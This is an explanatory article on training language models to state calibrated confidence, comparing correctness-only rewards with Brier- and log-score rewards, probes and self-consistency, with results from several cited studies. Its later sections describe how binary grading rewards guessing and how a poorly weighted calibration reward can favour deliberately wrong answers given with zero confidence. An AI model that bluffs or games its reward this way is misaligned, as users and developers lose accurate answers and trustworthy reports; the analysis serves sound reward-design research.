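# Confidence-Based Rewards as an Alternative to External Truth Checks in Language Model Training

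## Honesty, confidence and the rewards that could train them

A language model learns in two broad stages. It first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developers then change how it answers. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For questions of fact or mathematics, developers usually compute the reward by comparing the answer with an outside source, such as a reference answer or a fact-checker. A reward computed this way is an external-truth reward.

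A correct answer to check against is not always available, and checking the answer alone doesn't measure how confident the model was. Researchers have therefore tried rewards based on the model's own confidence. These rewards are attractive partly because they might train honesty, which an external check may or may not do. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on what honesty means for a model.

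### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

Truthfulness is saying what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes. Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and it answers "1932". The answer can be honest or not, and truthful or not, in every combination:

| | The bridge opened in 1932 | The bridge opened in another year |
|---|---|---|
| **The model believes 1932** | Honest and truthful | Honest but not truthful (a sincere error) |
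| **The model believes another year** | Truthful but not honest (an accidental truth) | Neither |

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the sincere error with a football referee who must rule on offside from what the linesmen report. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. On this occasion they are wrong, and the referee repeats their call in good faith. For the accidental truth, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) turns to Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins, so he tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. By bad luck the man is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. A fact-checker who graded both statements would pass Ibbieta and fail the referee. (Philosophers often call a statement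 "truthful" when the speaker believes it, which is the reverse of the usage here.)

*Truthful AI* (2021) adds a third property, being "undeluded", to honesty and truthfulness. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that never states anything is perfectly honest under this definition, so honesty is worth little unless the system also answers questions.

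Researchers have to decide what counts as a model's belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define it as the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. They ask the question three times in neutral wording, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. According to *Truthful AI*, a good method should ascribe beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Consistent answers and internal computations both reappear below as sources of reward.

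Beliefs also vary in strength. Suppose the model gives 1932 a 60% chance and every other year much less. Friedl and colleagues would count an unqualified "1932" as honest, because they define the honest answer as the speaker's best guess. They considered asking for credences (degrees of belief) instead but decided against it, partly because language models mostly make plain assertions. A stricter standard requires both the best guess and the speaker's confidence in it. Under that standard, the honest reply is "1932, but I'm only about 60% sure," because "1932" alone overstates the model's confidence. Confidence-based rewards make sense mainly as attempts to train this stricter kind of honesty.

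### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. In each round of training, the policy samples some outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The update doesn't depend on why an output scored well, so any feature that tends to accompany a high reward becomes more common, whether or not the developers intended it.

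Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), settles what counts as high by comparison. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and computes an "advantage" for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update reinforces the right answers and suppresses the wrong ones. When all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the policy then learns nothing from that prompt, however many of the answers were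 wrong.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no sampling during training. It trains the model on fixed pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. People usually supply the preferences, but any signal that can rank two outputs can be used, including a measure of confidence.

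Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model they started from. DPO has this penalty built into its objective. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to outputs for which the reward is accurate and preserves variety. It matters most where the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

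### Why paying for right answers pays for guessing

The standard external-truth reward for reasoning models is 1 if a verifier (a program, another model or a person) marks the output correct and 0 if it doesn't. Training with this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's web article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. In the research paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who bluff in exams because blanks score nothing. They also prove that abstaining is never the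 best response under 1-or-0 grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key.

GRPO can train a model to guess when only correct answers earn a reward. Suppose the policy samples eight replies to a birthday question: seven say "I don't know" and one names a date. If the date is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the guess isn't penalized. If the date is right, the guess has an advantage of about 2.65 and each "I don't know" has one of about −0.38. Lucky guesses are rare, but over thousands of questions they are all that changes the policy in such groups, and they always push it toward guessing.

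RLVR can still encourage honesty. Friedl and colleagues point out that if an infallible checker rewards truth, the best policy is to say whatever one thinks most likely, which is honesty as they define it. The same argument doesn't apply to a checker with predictable mistakes. RLVR also ignores how strongly the model believes its answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers models that give an answer and a confidence $c$, and writes the reward as a pair of functions, $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. RLVR is the case where $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$ for every $c$, so a model that always claims 99% confidence gets the same reward for the same answer as one that accurately reports 60%. A fixed penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, but the reward still doesn't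 depend on $c$.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model's stated confidence is the probability of being right that it gives in its output, as a number or in words. The usual test is calibration. Kalai and colleagues, following a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

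Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence. Within each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

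$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and reports 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the confidence scores don't help anyone identify which 40 answers are wrong.

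The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For the model that always gives 60% confidence, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Suppose a second model also gets 60 of 100 questions right. It gives 90% confidence on fifty questions and gets 45 of them right, and it gives 30% confidence on the other fifty and gets 15 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is about 0.81, and a user who checks only the 30% answers will catch 35 of the 40 mistakes.

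A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it assigns 99% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 98% to each of its 40 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is about 0.39. A good confidence report has to do well on both measures, and proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting the true probability, reward both.

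Both measures compare what a model states with what turned out to be true, not with what the model believes, so they measure truthfulness rather than honesty. The model that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its internal states might distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, in which case it is withholding information. A model can also report its confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated because that confidence is wrong, as in the referee's sincere error.

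### Four signals of confidence

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since one can ask for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes prompting a model for its best guess and a confidence percentage. In longer text, models express confidence through wording such as "almost certainly" or "some records suggest". This wording is linguistically calibrated if it lets a reader form calibrated forecasts.

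Other signals do not depend on what the model states about itself. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found that inconsistent answers can help detect false statements, and that a model's internal activations (the numbers its network computes while producing an output) carry information about accuracy and uncertainty. If seven of ten sampled answers to the bridge question are 1932, the self-consistency of that answer is 0.7. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread, so "1932" and "it opened in '32" count as one answer.

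Researchers read a model's activations by fitting a probe, a small classifier. Damani and colleagues use one to estimate confidence, not as a reward. Their probe takes a weighted sum of the activations in the model's last layer and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. They fit its weights to examples labeled right or wrong.

All four signals can serve as rewards, but they make very different demands on outside truth:

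| What is measured | What is rewarded | Where outside truth enters |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in an answer | A stated probability close to the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) | Throughout training: every scored answer needs a correctness label |
| Confidence as worded in long text | Text from which a reader can form calibrated forecasts | Throughout training: the forecasts, or the separate claims, need checking against the facts |
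| Agreement among the model's own samples | An answer that matches most of the others, or a low spread of meanings | Nowhere: the reward needs no labels |
| A probe's reading of internal activations | Output with a favourable reading, such as claims that the probe does not flag as false | Only when researchers fit the probe: the reward itself then needs no labels |

A confidence-based reward can still depend on outside truth. Scoring stated confidence uses the same labels as RLVR but draws more training signal from them. Agreement is the only one of the four that needs no labels at any stage. A probe needs a limited set of labelled examples, and can then supply rewards for an unlimited number of unlabelled ones as long as its readings stay accurate.

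The signals also differ in how closely they measure honesty, which is a relation between a statement and a belief. RLVR compares the statement with the world. A score on stated confidence does too, and it involves belief only indirectly, because a policy without better information can do no better, on average, than to report the confidence it has. Agreement compares statements with other statements, so a model that repeats the same falsehood ten times gets the full reward, whether or not it believes the falsehood. Only the probe is meant to compare a statement with something like the belief itself, and researchers fitted the probe before training began to change the model.

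## Scoring stated confidence with Brier and log rewards

The most direct way to train stated confidence is to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, check the answer, and compute a reward from how well the confidence fits the result. Some formulas would teach the model to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right then loses 0.42 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.30 if it states 1.0.

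### Scores that peak at the true probability

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other stated probability gives a worse expected score. RLVR's reward is proper only in the weak sense that Tan and colleagues define, because every stated confidence earns the same reward.

As before, $p$ is the probability that an answer is right and $c$ the stated confidence. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome. Low scores are good, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. On average it comes to

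$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

Only the term $(c-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. The other term, $p(1-p)$, comes from uncertainty about the outcome. At $p = 0.7$ it is 0.21 for any $c$.

The log score pays $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its average is $p\ln c+(1-p)\ln(1-c)$, and the slope of that average with respect to $c$ is

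$$\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

The slope is positive when $c$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal, and negative when $c$ is above $p$, so this reward also peaks at $c = p$.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 99.9% confidence, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit.

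Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain whether an answer is right, even though the answer either matches the reference or doesn't. In practice, the probability $p$ that a given answer is right is the share of right answers among all the cases that the policy can't tell apart.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

A scoring rule on its own gives no reason to answer well, since a model that gives a hopeless answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore add the usual payment for being right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

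$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

and its average is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

With the Brier score, a model that reports its confidence accurately earns an expected reward of $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating exactly how likely that is, as Damani and colleagues prove. With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn a higher reward.

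*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) makes the formula less arbitrary by relating it to how users act on answers. Each user has a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and acts on an answer only if the stated confidence reaches it. Acting on a right answer gains the user $1-t$, and acting on a wrong one loses $t$. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the RLCR reward is exactly twice the users' average result. For example, when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, users with thresholds below 0.7 gain on average by acting, and users with higher thresholds lose. A stated confidence of 0.7 therefore leads all the users who would gain, and no one who would lose, to act.

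### One training step

In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, each prompt contains a question, eight paragraphs of source text and instructions on format. The model must write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and then a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own marked field. The model samples 32 outputs per prompt. A program extracts each answer, compares it with the reference answer and computes $R$. A separate format reward encourages the model to include all the fields in this order.

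Four outputs are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Output | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | RLVR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Right, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.02 | −0.5 |

Each output's advantage here is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes the two right outputs more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, as RLVR would, but it penalises the confident mistake most. Unlike RLVR, RLCR also learns from groups in which every answer is wrong, because it still favours the outputs that stated less confidence.

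On any single question, the reward favours high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, so one group alone doesn't push confidence toward a value such as 0.3. But over many questions, if the policy is right on 30% of those that lack a certain kind of evidence, the upward and downward pushes on its confidence balance at 0.3.

Damani and colleagues use GRPO without a KL penalty. They also leave out its division by the group's standard deviation, because it might weaken learning from extreme miscalibration. He and colleagues show why the division matters. In a group with only two distinct rewards, the divided advantages depend on how many outputs got each reward and not on the gap between the rewards. For example, if half the outputs in a group of wrong answers have confidence 0.2 and half have 0.3, the advantages after division are +1 and −1, the same as if the confidences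 were 0.1 and 1.0.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no instruction training. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs in place, and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

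They mainly compared their method with a model trained by RLVR on the same data, which they asked for its confidence after training. They also tried to get better confidence estimates for the RLVR model's answers without asking it. They trained two separate classifiers, each a full copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether the answers were right, fitted a linear probe to the RLVR model's last layer, and measured the probability that model gave to the words of its own answer.

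| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR + classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
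| RLVR + probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR + answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the unfamiliar datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, but a typical gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for users to rely on the stated confidence. The classifiers nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but did worse on the other datasets, even though they need a second large model.

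The results favored RLCR less clearly when the models were trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics collection. On mathematics tests, RLCR and RLVR were about equally accurate (72.7% and 72.9%), and RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifiers also reached 0.10 and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR and 0.27 for the better classifier.

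### Does training on correctness alone harm calibration?

The RLVR model stated near-certainty about almost everything. Its ECE equals its error rate on both HotpotQA (0.37) and the unfamiliar datasets (0.46), as expected from a model that always states about 100% confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model happened to look well calibrated because every method got roughly 90% of the questions right.

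It is less clear how much of this overconfidence RLVR caused, because the base model was overconfident too. On HotpotQA, the base model's ECE was worse, and RLVR improved it by raising accuracy while confidence stayed near the maximum. RLVR worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, after RLVR on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48 and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on such tasks hardly changed (0.49 to 0.50).

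Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the problem comes from how reinforcement learning works. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs, matches the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the training data. GRPO and similar methods keep raising the probability of any output with even a slight advantage until the model is nearly certain of it. They argue that DPO has a similar effect because it rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected output.

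Their experiment supports only part of this. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data and measured confidence from the model's output probabilities, for instance the probability of "Yes" when they asked whether its answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO lowered ECE slightly, to 0.135, and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809. DPO lowered ECE to 0.117 but also lowered AUROC, to 0.785. So GRPO didn't fix the model's confidence, but it didn't make the problem worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what a first round does. The success of supervised fine-tuning fits the theory of scoring rules, because its training objective on yes-or-no questions about correctness is the log score.

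The safest reading is that models start out overconfident and RLVR does nothing to correct it, while on unfamiliar tasks the overconfidence sometimes grows.

### Written doubts and contradictory answers

RLCR differs from RLVR in its reward and also in making the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the two by changing the instructions at test time:

| Model | Written analysis | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE | Average length on HotpotQA (tokens) |
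|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLVR | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLVR | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the written analysis adds a little. To test whether the analysis was informative, the researchers also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the models' outputs, with the stated confidence removed. Small classifiers did better with RLCR's outputs, which included the analysis, than with RLVR's. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, presumably because it could detect the weak points in a solution without the analysis.

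The written analyses in mathematics were generic, so Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up gave the best calibration of all (an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere), but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Most of the loss came from a formatting habit, not from the model forgetting what it knew, as they had first suspected. Its outputs showed that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt, telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions, brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

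Contradictory answers are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to read stated confidence as belief. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1 if the model's beliefs are coherent. A model would exceed that limit if it gave 1932 a confidence of 0.8 in one reply and 1934 a confidence of 0.7 in the next. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by much less than RLVR's. The reward scores each output separately, so it penalizes contradictions only through the miscalibration they cause, and little prevents them outside the training data.

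### Scoring confidence after the answer is fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trains a model's stated confidence without training its answers. The model first answers a question. The training program then treats that answer as fixed text, and the model generates only a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score of that confidence, and the update applies only to the confidence. The model can't improve its reward by choosing an easier or worse answer, so it doesn't need a separate reward for correctness.

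The log of zero is undefined, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. On an 11-point scale, this affects only 0 and 10. A wrong answer with confidence 10 is then penalized by 6.9 (before they rescale the reward), and one with confidence 9 by 2.3. To maximize its expected reward, a model should say 10 rather than 9 only if its chance of being right is above about 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95%.

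They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. For comparison they trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, on the activations of the same model. Each cell below gives ECE and then AUROC:

| Test set | Before training | Trained probe | Rewarding Doubt |
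|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training task) | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.82 | 0.02 / 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%, as the design intends, so the rise in AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 is informative about honesty. It shows that the model's stated confidence became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state already contained information about correctness, which it couldn't express without training. The probe's AUROC of 0.82 supports this conclusion. Training may instead have taught the model which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong. The smaller gains on MedQA and CommonsenseQA suggest that some of what it learned was specific to the training task.

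The method also worked on QAMPARI, where each question has several answers and the model rates each one. Training on that dataset reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.08. Results on other models were more mixed, with a final TriviaQA ECE of 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.09 on Gemma-2-9B, 0.13 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 on Qwen2.5-3B. The probe was better calibrated on all four, while Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three.

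Damani and colleagues compared a similar design with their own, RLCR. They used the Brier score to train only the analysis and confidence of the finished RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and HotpotQA ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' high AUROC shows that separate training can work well from a different starting model.

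### Confidence in the reasoning and in several answers

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's extension of RLCR, asks for a second number $r$, the model's confidence that its reasoning is correct, and subtracts another penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

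The weights $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ set the strength of the penalty, which pulls the two confidences together after a right answer and penalizes confidence in the reasoning behind a wrong one. The correctness label is still the only external source of truth, since nothing checks the reasoning itself.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math and tested it on six mathematics sets and six unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar sets, RL-ARC had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.50 for RLVR. Its accuracy there was 47.3%, between RLCR's 46.0% and RLVR's 47.6%. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC's ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

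It isn't clear that the extra number works by capturing flaws in the reasoning. With both penalties active, the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for $c$. If both weights are 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns the most by stating about 0.63. Since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, a reward that favours lower numbers would help there regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Lee and Lee's ablation is consistent with this explanation. The penalty on wrong answers produced the whole improvement in ECE, which reached 0.15 when they used that penalty alone. With only that penalty, a model earns the most by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning.

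*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. The model reasons once, lists three different answers and gives each a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. This seems a natural way to fix contradictory confidence, because the model has to consider the alternatives together. In one of the paper's medical examples, the model gives tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3.

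On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that often have more than one acceptable diagnosis, the method calibrated the model's confidence in its top answer well. The ECE was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list three answers with no score on confidence. However, the top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary RLCR. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, ECE for the top answer fell from 0.54 to 0.37, which is still poor.

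On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three-answer model was worse calibrated than ordinary RLCR, with a top-answer ECE of 0.31 versus 0.13. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to give three confidences that add up to 1. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the sum should usually have been far lower. The reward penalized this tendency, but the model rarely produced confidences with a different sum during training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the policy samples.

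### Other models and larger ones

RLCR's main result has also held in other small models. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. ECE was 0.38 under RLVR and 0.09 under RLCR for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.36 and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy differed by less than a point for both models. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward on four datasets, and on most of them its accuracy was close to that of correctness-only training.

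Lee and Lee's reruns are less favourable on accuracy. On mathematics, RLCR scored lower than RLVR with both Qwen2.5-7B (54.8% against 56.9%) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (52.1% against 59.5%). In theory, the Brier term does not reduce accuracy, but the proof applies to the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach.

He and colleagues tested the largest model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, training it on mathematics and HotpotQA and evaluating it on eight benchmarks. To measure overconfidence, they considered a user who accepts only answers above some confidence target, from 0 to 0.9, and recorded how far the accuracy of the accepted answers fell short of the target. The shortfall averaged 0.130 under RLVR and 0.092 under RLCR across the benchmarks, with almost identical accuracy (52.3% and 52.1%). With a 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR did not reduce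 this shortfall, although it improved a broader score that also credits useful answers.

Nearly all of the gain at 30 billion parameters came from mathematics and science. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the shortfall fell from 0.221 to zero. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts on which the model got only about 9% right, it barely changed, from 0.372 to 0.367. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions reflect missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence training can help. Their own method, which puts the confidence target in the prompt and trains the model to answer or abstain, didn't reduce the shortfall on this test either, but it did somewhat better overall because the model abstained more and so gave fewer wrong answers. They also found that the RLCR model stated only round values such as 0.1 or 0.2, although the prompt didn't restrict it to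 one decimal place.

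## Deliberate wrong answers and the design of combined rewards

A model can easily achieve perfect calibration by deliberately answering every question with nonsense and giving each answer 0% confidence, because its confidence then matches its accuracy exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this case to argue that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, where a model confidently invents falsehoods. They also describe the reverse case of a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence. It never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

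A proper scoring rule has the same weakness if it is the only term in the reward. Under the Brier score, a calibrated attempt with probability $p$ of being right loses $p(1-p)$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong loses nothing if it is given with zero confidence. An answer that is certain to be right would also lose nothing if given with full confidence, but a policy can't guarantee a right answer, while it can always produce a wrong one. Training can reinforce wrong answers without any intention on the policy's part, as long as some sampled outputs are hopeless answers with low confidence and they outscore the real attempts.

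Such a model reports its confidence honestly, since it assigns none to an answer it has no grounds for. However, it withholds its best guess. RLCR's reward for correctness makes the best guess score higher, but a correctness reward does this only if it is large enough relative to the calibration term.

### How much weight calibration can bear

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the Brier term has weight $k$. A right answer stated with confidence $c$ then earns $1-k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-kc^2$. A model that makes a real attempt and states $c = p$ earns on average

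$$p\left[1-k(1-p)^2\right]-(1-p)kp^2 = p-kp(1-p) = p(1-k+kp)$$

When the model's stated confidence matches its chance $p$ of being right, RLCR, which uses $k = 1$, gives an average reward of $p^2$, which is never negative. With $k = 2$, the average is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. For example, if the model has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence, a right answer scores 0.02 and a wrong one scores −0.18, so the average is −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, so it is the better choice. With $k = 1$, the same attempt averages 0.09. A deliberate error scores better than an attempt whenever $p$ is below $(k-1)/k$, so $k = 1$ is the largest weight on the Brier term that never favors deliberate errors.

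The log score does worse. If a right answer earns $1+\ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$, the highest possible average reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative until $p$ reaches about 0.65.

| Chance of being right | Brier, $k=1$ | Brier, $k=2$ | Log, $k=1$ | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0 |
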